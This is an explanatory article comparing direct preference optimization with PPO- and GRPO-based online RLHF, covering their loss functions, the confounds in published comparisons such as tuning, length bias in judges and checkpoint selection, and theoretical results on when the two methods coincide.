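# DPO and online RLHF compared: what controlled experiments show

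## How DPO and online RLHF learn from preferences

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting model writes fluently but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. They start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses to prompts. They then use preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons where a person or another language model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons are attractive training data because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

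Developers train language models on preference judgments in two main ways. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network to predict the judgments. The language model then writes new responses during training, and RLHF shifts it towards those the second network scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO fits the language model directly to a stored set of comparisons, without a second network or new responses, which makes it much simpler to run. Researchers have argued since 2023 over whether that simplicity lowers quality, and interpreting their experiments requires knowing what each method computes.

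### The shared goal

Both methods aim at the same quantity. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives every possible response a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$; researchers borrow a word from reinforcement learning and call this model the policy. A frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, serves as the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The goal is then

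$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The reward $r(x,y)$ scores how good a response is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from a collection $D$ and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, over the policy's own responses. The log-ratio is 0 when both models give a response the same probability and about 0.7 when training has made the response twice as likely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, a divergence of 10 lowers the objective as much as losing one point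 of reward.

The penalty matters because the reward is usually an estimate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from that text can get high scores for bad answers. When further gains in the training score make true quality worse, researchers call it over-optimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer for each prompt.

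### The online pipeline

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Every ranking splits into preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score.

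To turn comparisons into scores, the recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

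$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Some error always remains. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

In the online stage, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that response. The updated policy then writes again. This stage doesn't require human labels, and InstructGPT's training used 31,000 unlabeled prompts for it. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave math responses a reward of 1 or 0 using a program that can match different written forms of the same answer, such as 2/4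 and 1/2.

For the update InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO makes several updates on each batch of samples, and the danger is that the policy lurches too far on the strength of one batch. So for each token (a word or piece of a word) PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between its probability under the policy now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximizes

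$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage stops improving the objective once that probability has risen by 20%. Lowering the probability of a token with negative advantage stops improving it after a 20% fall. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full correction in place. On seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The networks in those tests were tiny, but language-model training adopted the same formula.

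To judge whether a response is better than expected, PPO trains a value network to predict the eventual reward from the prompt and the text so far. This network complicates training because it is typically about as large as the policy and has to make a prediction at every token, although the reward model usually scores only the finished response. InstructGPT initialized its value network from the reward model and subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token. A PPO run of this kind uses four networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and value network.

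Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Suppose four attempts at a math problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two correct responses get an advantage of +0.5 and the two wrong ones −0.5, and every token in a response shares that response's advantage. The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group:

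$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect when nearly all responses in a group get the same reward. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct answer among 64 would have an advantage of 0.98 before the division and about 7.9 after it. PPO's clipped formula then uses these advantages, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

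Not every run called GRPO uses this recipe. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean but skip the division. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong, since these provide no useful relative advantages, and omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, a run no longer optimizes the shared objective above, so comparing it with DPO compares two objectives as well as two algorithms.

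### The DPO loss

DPO minimizes the following quantity over a set of preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

For any reward function, the policy that best meets the shared goal has a known form. Solving that form for the reward of a response gives $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss in terms of the policy's probabilities. Under idealized assumptions, DPO and online RLHF lead to the same policy.

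Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair has a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen response about seven times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about a twentieth. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy equaled the reference model, so the margin was 0 and the loss was about 0.69. The pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(-0.5)$, which is about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. If the policy ranked the two responses the wrong way round by the same margin, this factor would be about 0.62.

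The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin and the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response is now less likely than it was under the reference model. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO runs that lower the probability of both responses but lower the rejected one's more. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no pair and that nobody has judged. Lambert lists this as one possible reason online methods can do better, but says its practical effect is not well known.

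### Two choices inside "DPO versus PPO"

The DPO formula doesn't depend on who wrote the two responses. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes them and people label them, but Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer reusing public datasets, which are often full of text from other models. In that case, they advised first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. This helps only at the start of training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the initial mismatch between the dataset and the SFT model from a second mismatch that grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

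The remedy is to collect new responses, which researchers do at very different rates. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed iterative DPO. They trained a model on the original pairs, had it write four responses to each prompt in a new set, scored these with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Then they trained again from the SFT model on both the old and new pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the rate. A copy of the policy writes the responses, and they sync it with the policy every $s$ updates. Fully online training has $s = 1$, offline training never syncs the copy, and they call the settings in between, from 5 to 100, semi-online.

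In online DPO, Guo and colleagues sample two responses at every step and use a larger language model to pick the better one. A more common version, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), samples several responses, scores them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Unlike offline DPO, this version needs a reward model, but it still doesn't need a value network.

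| Method | Loss | Source of the training responses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO loss on pairs | A fixed set from before training, by the SFT model or by other models |
| Iterative DPO | DPO loss on pairs | The latest model, once per round of training |
| Semi-online DPO | DPO loss on pairs | A copy of the policy, refreshed every few steps |
| Online DPO | DPO loss on pairs | The current policy, at every step |
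| PPO | Clipped loss, advantage from a value network | The current policy, or one a few updates old |
| GRPO | Clipped loss, advantage from the group average | The current policy, or one a few updates old |

Papers use these labels less consistently than the table suggests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies iterative DPO as on-policy, meaning it learns from the current policy's responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such batch-by-batch methods only partially online, strictly speaking. The important detail in an experiment is how many times the policy is updated between generating a response and training on it.

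Comparing offline DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses, so a win for PPO could come from either. Comparing offline with online DPO isolates the effect of the source, provided that both use the same judge. Comparing online DPO with PPO or GRPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss, but the methods still use different information from the same samples. Given four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, DPO trains on one correct and one wrong response and ignores the other two, whereas GRPO trains on all four. When the reward is graded, DPO also discards the size of the difference, because a pair records only which response scored higher.

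In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, offline DPO learned from stored human preferences, while online DPO learned from preferences labeled by PaLM 2-L, a Google model much larger than the one being trained. Human raters clearly preferred the online version, but that result doesn't separate the benefit of fresh responses from any benefit of a different, and perhaps more consistent, source of labels.

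### What a fair comparison must match

A comparison of the two methods should hold the following fixed, or at least report them:

- the starting model, which normally doubles as the reference model;
- the labels, so that the pairs that train the DPO policy also train PPO's reward model;
- the prompts, since online training can draw on prompts that have no labels;
- the number of sampled responses, both per prompt and in total;
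- compute, including the cost of training the reward model and of generating text;
- the distance of the final policy from the reference model, in KL divergence;
- tuning effort, meaning how many settings and checkpoints the researchers tried for each method.

Some of these items are easy to get wrong. In iterative training, the reference model itself may change. *AIPO* (2024) describes a pipeline that replaces it in each round, so a model can stay close to its latest reference while moving far from the SFT model. Papers report tuning effort the least consistently. Xu and colleagues trained their own DPO models, averaged the results over three random seeds, and compared them with a PPO model that another team had trained.

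No experiment can equalize every item on the list, because some of them are what make the methods different. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came close to equalizing the first three. They started both methods from the same SFT model, trained the DPO policy and the PPO reward model on the same pairs, and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. As they note, PPO still learned from additional responses that it generated during training. Without those responses, there would be no online training to test. Giving DPO an equal number of new responses would require labeling them, and if a reward model does the labeling, the method is no longer offline DPO.

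Compute is also hard to match. Generating text is usually slow, so an online run uses more compute than one pass of DPO over the same pairs. More passes of DPO could make up the difference, but repeating the same pairs adds no new information and can do harm. In Guo and colleagues' summarization test, offline DPO began to overfit at around 3,500 steps and its win rate dropped sharply. Spending the money saved on compute on more human comparisons would help DPO more, but then the two methods would no longer use the same number of labels.

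DPO and PPO runs with the same $\beta$ can end at quite different distances from the reference model. Lambert describes $\beta$ in DPO as directly setting the KL distance, because training moves toward the one optimal policy that the data and $\beta$ define. This is true at the optimum, but real runs stop short of it. The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the stored responses. Log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −1 and −6, but describe different policies. PPO instead applies its KL penalty to text the policy has just generated. Researchers can compare checkpoints at equal KL distance, but those checkpoints will rarely have had the same number of updates.

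Equal tuning can also mean two things, either giving each method the same number of trial runs or tuning each equally well. PPO has more settings to tune than offline DPO, including the clipping range, value network training and sampling details, so ten trial runs each may tune DPO well and PPO badly. Tuning both equally well takes more runs for PPO, and each of those runs uses more compute.

So an experimenter has to choose what to match, and that choice determines what the experiment tests. Matching the labels, as Ivison and colleagues did, tests which method makes better use of a given set of judgments when computing time is not a constraint. A team with plenty of cheap AI labels and few processors would want to match compute. Someone worried about over-optimization would want to compare how much true quality each method gains for a given distance from the reference model.

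## The first comparisons and what distorted them

The belief that DPO is both simpler and better than online RLHF began with the paper that introduced DPO. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks: continuing movie reviews with positive sentiment, summarizing Reddit posts, and replying to a user's message. The models had at most about six billion parameters, which was small even then.

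| Task | Model trained with DPO | Source of preference labels | Judge | Source of the PPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | GPT-2 Large | Sentiment classifier | The same classifier | The authors' own training and tuning |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J | People | GPT-4 and people | Same SFT model as DPO, trainer not stated |
| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | People | GPT-4 | A public checkpoint |

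### The original experiments

The movie-review test is the most controlled of the three, because the researchers could compute the true reward. The SFT model wrote four continuations of each opening, and a classifier ranked them by how positive they were. Rafailov and colleagues then trained each method at several penalty strengths, 22 runs in total, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's score directly, which avoided errors from a learned reward model. The researchers tested that version in two setups, one with a public library's default settings and one with larger batches, normalized rewards and further tuning.

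DPO reached a higher reward than PPO with the true reward at the same KL distance, so PPO had failed to find a reward that was reachable. The test is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize on a simple task, but weak evidence about what well-run PPO can achieve.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written references. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With about 270 judgments, the margin of error is about six points if the judgments are independent. Rafailov and colleagues don't state who trained the PPO model, so readers can't tell how carefully it was tuned. They also note that they barely tuned DPO's $\beta$, so DPO may have had room to improve too.

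The dialogue test contains no real comparison with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. They took a larger public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the plain Pythia-2.8B base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, in which the fine-tuned model generates 128 responses and a reward model picks one. DPO did as well or better with far less computation per response. The test did not show whether a working PPO run would have matched best-of-128.

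### The success of open DPO models

DPO spread slowly at first. Lambert recalls that developers took some months to work out which data to use and to discover that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first popular model trained with DPO, and Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B followed. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that by early 2024, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had been trained partly with DPO.

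This record made DPO look like the winner, but almost nobody was releasing competing PPO models. In *RLHF roundup*, a mid-2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called his team's new PPO models the first decent ones in quite a while, perhaps since Stable Vicuna in April 2023. Prominent colleagues had told him that the open tools for large-scale RLHF were largely broken. He had also heard privately that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, though the people who claimed this hadn't specified the tests.

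A leaderboard full of DPO models therefore mostly shows which method open developers could run. A DPO model could also lead because of its data alone. Lambert observed that switching between popular preference datasets normally changed results more than switching between algorithm variants. In his later textbook, he judges that DPO performs slightly worse than PPO in controlled comparisons and attributes its continued use to its simplicity.

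### Unequal training

A badly tuned PPO baseline makes DPO look better by comparison. In an extreme case, the public dialogue checkpoint did no better than a base model without preference training. Xu, Fu and colleagues later found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO's results depended on settings including batch size, advantage normalization and a slowly updated reference model. A team can choose all of these poorly and still get a PPO model that improves on its SFT model, so the baseline looks sound.

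PPO is also easy to code incorrectly. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit summarization with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and documented more than 20 implementation details needed for a faithful reproduction.

One concerns dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Before the first update on a batch, the probability ratio $\rho_t$ in PPO's formula should be exactly 1. Dropout makes two calculations of the same probability differ, so the ratio is not 1 even though the policy hasn't changed. The same mismatch makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

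Many programs use the same marker to end a text and to fill the empty space when they batch texts of different lengths. Supervised training ignores filler, so it ignores the real endings too, and the model may never learn to stop. A missing end marker disrupts the reward, because the reward model learned to give a meaningful score only at that marker. Huang and colleagues used separate markers and gave any summary without an ending a fixed score of −1.

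With these details in place, GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B PPO model to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model, of similar size, had won about 57% of comparisons on the same task. The difference is a reason to doubt the earlier baseline's quality but doesn't measure it, because the two experiments used different base models and judges, and GPT-3.5 may be the more lenient judge.

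Implementation errors mostly make DPO look better by comparison, because its loss has no sampling, value network or end-marker score to get wrong. A few choices can make PPO look better instead. One is leaving out reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. In Huang and colleagues' tests, PPO without whitening wrote longer summaries and won more often. When they compared summaries of similar length, PPO did about equally well with and without whitening.

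A different mismatch arises when other models wrote the responses in the preference data. The Reddit dataset compares text from many sources, with 47 distinct pairings of sources in its training portion. In the dialogue dataset, an unidentified large model wrote the responses. Lambert calls the use of other models' responses the largest proposed reason, apart from falling response probabilities, for a lower ceiling on DPO's performance. This mismatch usually makes PPO look better in comparisons, because its policy learns from its own text.

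PPO is also partly subject to this problem, because its reward model has to score text unlike the text it was trained on. The validation portion of the Reddit data contains 241 pairings, and the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' 1B reward model on individual batches ranged from 51%, about chance, to 77%. The bias could also reverse when a much stronger model wrote the responses, because DPO then trains directly on the better text, while that text affects PPO's policy only through the reward model's scores.

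Unequal inputs can favor either method. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, PPO trained on additional unlabeled Reddit prompts that DPO never saw, which should have helped PPO. On news articles, with no further training, DPO still beat the reference summaries more often, 36% of the time against 26% for PPO. Compute differs even more. PPO in Huang and colleagues' setup generated a million summaries, cycling through its prompts more than eight times, while one pass over the preference data covers 92,858 pairs. Comparing only win rates favors PPO because it leaves out this extra compute.

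### Judges that favor long responses

Most comparisons use a language model as the judge, and its bias toward longer answers can decide the result. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. When they asked it only which summary was better, it preferred DPO to PPO in 47% of cases. Asking for conciseness as well reversed the result, raising DPO's share to 54%, closer to the 58% from human judges.

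Both training methods tend to lengthen responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in PPO, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions, PPO raised the average response from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared PPO with the SFT model on responses of similar length, grouped in bands 20 tokens wide, only 2% of the reward gain remained. The remaining share was 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the SFT model already wrote close to the length limit.

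They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when a response has the target length $L$, which they set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting policies with the SFT model:

| Dataset | PPO with a learned reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight SFT responses |
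|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Synthetic conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The middle columns are nearly identical, so a win over the SFT model is weak evidence that PPO has learned anything subtle from human preferences. The last column rules out the simplest explanation, that the judges just preferred longer responses. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 and won. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steers the policy away from padding and towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length formula's win rate fell on all three datasets.

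DPO has the same problem with length. Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the two human-labeled datasets from the original DPO experiments. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. DPO learned from this slight difference to write responses about twice as long as those in the data. The reward implied by DPO's log-ratios had little or no correlation with length in the data, so inspecting the stored pairs would not have revealed the problem. On the policy's own responses, length explained 30–46% of the variation in that reward.

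Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO margin:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a margin of 0.5 instead of 0. The loss therefore gives that pair less weight, as if the model had already partly learned it, and gives more weight to pairs in which people chose the shorter response. Among runs with the same average response length, the corrected version raised GPT-4 win rates by nearly 20% on dialogue and nearly 15% on summaries.

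This experiment also casts doubt on Rafailov and colleagues' original dialogue result, in which DPO reached its best performance within a few hundred steps. When Park and colleagues followed a similar run, the win rate peaked in the first tenth of the first pass over the data, just as responses became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept growing. The length-corrected run improved steadily over two passes and ended with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues conclude that the early peak probably came from GPT-4's bias towards longer responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the DPO loss itself, and presents a modified loss that shortened responses by 10–40% while improving performance.

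Length bias favors whichever model writes longer responses. Both PPO and DPO lengthen responses, by amounts that depend on the data and settings, so readers can't tell which method the bias favors unless a paper reports average lengths for both.

#### Correcting for length

The best-known correction is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Its original scores were easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo, itself the baseline, scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

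The correction fits a regression to the judge's past decisions. With the terms for the fixed baseline absorbed into those for the model, the predicted chance that model $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(a_m + c_m \tanh\!\big(\Delta / s\big) + d_m\, g_x\Big)$$

The first term, $a_m$, is the model's general strength. In the second, $\Delta$ is how much longer its response is than the baseline's, $s$ is the spread of these differences, and $c_m$ is the effect of length on that model's results. The tanh function flattens for large values, so a response that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The third term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. To estimate how the model would do at equal length, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. If $a_m = 0$, $c_m = 1$ and the third term is 0,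 a response longer by $s$ has a 68% chance of winning before the correction and 50% after.

A developer could game a crude version of this method by cutting off responses to questions that the model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the responses' length. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of $c_m$ to discourage this.

With the same concise and detailed prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The largest falls in rank were among open models with preference training, which suggests that some of their apparent success came from longer answers.

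The correction covers only length, but judges also respond to features such as lists. It estimates the result at equal length from responses of different lengths, so it may remove credit for useful detail as well as padding. Lambert's 2024 PPO models scored well on the corrected benchmark but were still very wordy, and he cited them as a reason not to trust AlpacaEval blindly.

### Temperature, checkpoints and random seeds

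Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to its probabilities. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, PPO did best at 0 and deteriorated at higher temperatures, eventually falling to the level of the base model. DPO deteriorated much less. When people compared PPO's summaries at temperatures 0 and 1, they preferred those at 1 only 17% of the time.

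A comparison at temperature 1 would therefore have made DPO look much better in that experiment, although another pair of models might behave differently. Neither temperature is obviously the right one. The training objective that both methods share is defined for samples at temperature 1, but a deployed system may use a lower setting, and Huang and colleagues trained PPO on samples at 0.7. Reporting results over a range of temperatures avoids having to choose one. Picking each method's best temperature on the test prompts makes both methods look better than they are, and favors the method whose results vary more.

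Choosing the PPO checkpoint with the highest score from the training reward model can introduce a similar bias. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs earned higher total reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Both policies had moved very far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and had learned to run words together without spaces.

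The 1B reward model was unreliable from the start, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8B model and 77% for the 6.9B model. When the reward model is this unreliable, choosing checkpoints by training reward hurts PPO and makes DPO look better by comparison, provided that an independent judge evaluates the final result. If the paper instead reports the training reward as its measure of quality, the comparison favors PPO, which optimized that score directly. DPO can benefit from checkpoint selection too. It peaked early in Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, so a team that picks the best checkpoint with a length-biased judge may select one where responses have become long but little else has improved.

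The two failed runs differed from the successful 1B runs only in the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the data and the tokens sampled. A team that trained PPO once at this size could have concluded either that it works or that it collapses. This error can favor either method. It makes DPO look better if a failed PPO run becomes the baseline, and PPO look better if researchers discard failed runs without reporting them and try again.

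The error bars in many papers don't show how much results would vary if the model were trained again. Park and colleagues judged 256 responses from each model and reported 90% confidence intervals, which at that sample size extend about five points either way around a win rate of 50%. These intervals only cover variation in which prompts and responses were sampled for one trained model. A lead of four points, like DPO's over PPO on Reddit summaries, therefore needs repeated training runs to establish it.

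### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did one team train both models from the same SFT model, and did it report how many settings it tried for each?
- Does the PPO model clearly beat its own SFT model according to a judge that played no part in training?
- Who wrote the responses in the preference pairs, and did the SFT model train on similar text first?
- Did either method receive additional prompts, labels or compute?
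- Does the paper report average response lengths, along with human judgments or a length-controlled score?
- Did the researchers choose checkpoints and temperatures on different prompts from those in the final test?
- Are there several seeds for each method, with the failed runs included?
- In math, could one model have gained by writing answers in a format that the automatic checker accepts?

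## What theory predicts when both methods use the same data

If DPO and PPO learn from the same preference pairs, it isn't obvious why either should produce a better policy. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from those pairs, and the responses that PPO samples later are scored by the reward model, not by people. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, states that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) apply it to preference training in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They add that sampling isn't strictly necessary, because someone with the reward model and unlimited computing time could work out the best policy without it.

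The inequality limits how much information each method has, but not how well it uses that information. One method could still perform better if it finds a good policy more easily, or if its errors about responses that appear in no preference pair are less harmful.

### The equivalence theorem

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference model. Each policy then implies a reward for every response, namely its log-probability, and reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward plus the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how varied its responses are. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model that best fits the pairs, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that best fits them directly, with log-probabilities in place of rewards. If reward models and policies can express the same reward functions,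 then

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) + H(\pi)\Big) \;=\; \hat\pi$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Both fits minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss, on the same pairs, over the same set of functions. They therefore find the same function, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$.
2. For any reward $r$, reinforcement learning finds the policy closest in KL divergence to the distribution proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$.
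3. With $r = \hat r$, that distribution is $\hat\pi$ itself. Reinforcement learning therefore ends at the policy that direct training had already found.

A second version restores the reference model and proves the same result for DPO and KL-penalized RLHF. The theorem needs neither a large dataset nor broad coverage, but it does assume the following:

- Reward models and policies can express exactly the same reward functions.
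- Every stage of training reaches the true optimum of its loss.
- Each loss has a single best solution. Otherwise the theorem applies to the sets of best solutions, and two runs may find different members of the same set.
- In the version with a reference model, the language model can express the policy that would be best among all conceivable policies.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the optimal RLHF policy to prefer the chosen responses, which it may not. Suppose the reference model makes a rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen response's true reward is 0.5 higher, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal RLHF policy still makes the rejected response about seven times as likely. But DPO has the same optimum, because the algebra linking rewards to log-ratios holds whichever response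 the policy prefers. The example therefore shows a limitation of the objective both methods share when the KL penalty is strong, rather than a difference between the methods.

The assumption of a single best solution is harder to defend. A preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the rest, so a flexible model can fit the preference pairs equally well in many ways.

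### A counterexample with three responses

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues present a theorem that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. The first part follows from the derivation of DPO. The log-ratios of the optimal policy reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible.

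For the second half, they give an example with one prompt, three possible responses, and a single preference pair in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference model gives these two responses equal probability, so the DPO loss simplifies to

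$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0 when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. DPO can therefore put 90% of the probability on $y_3$, a response that nobody has judged. PPO can't, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero.

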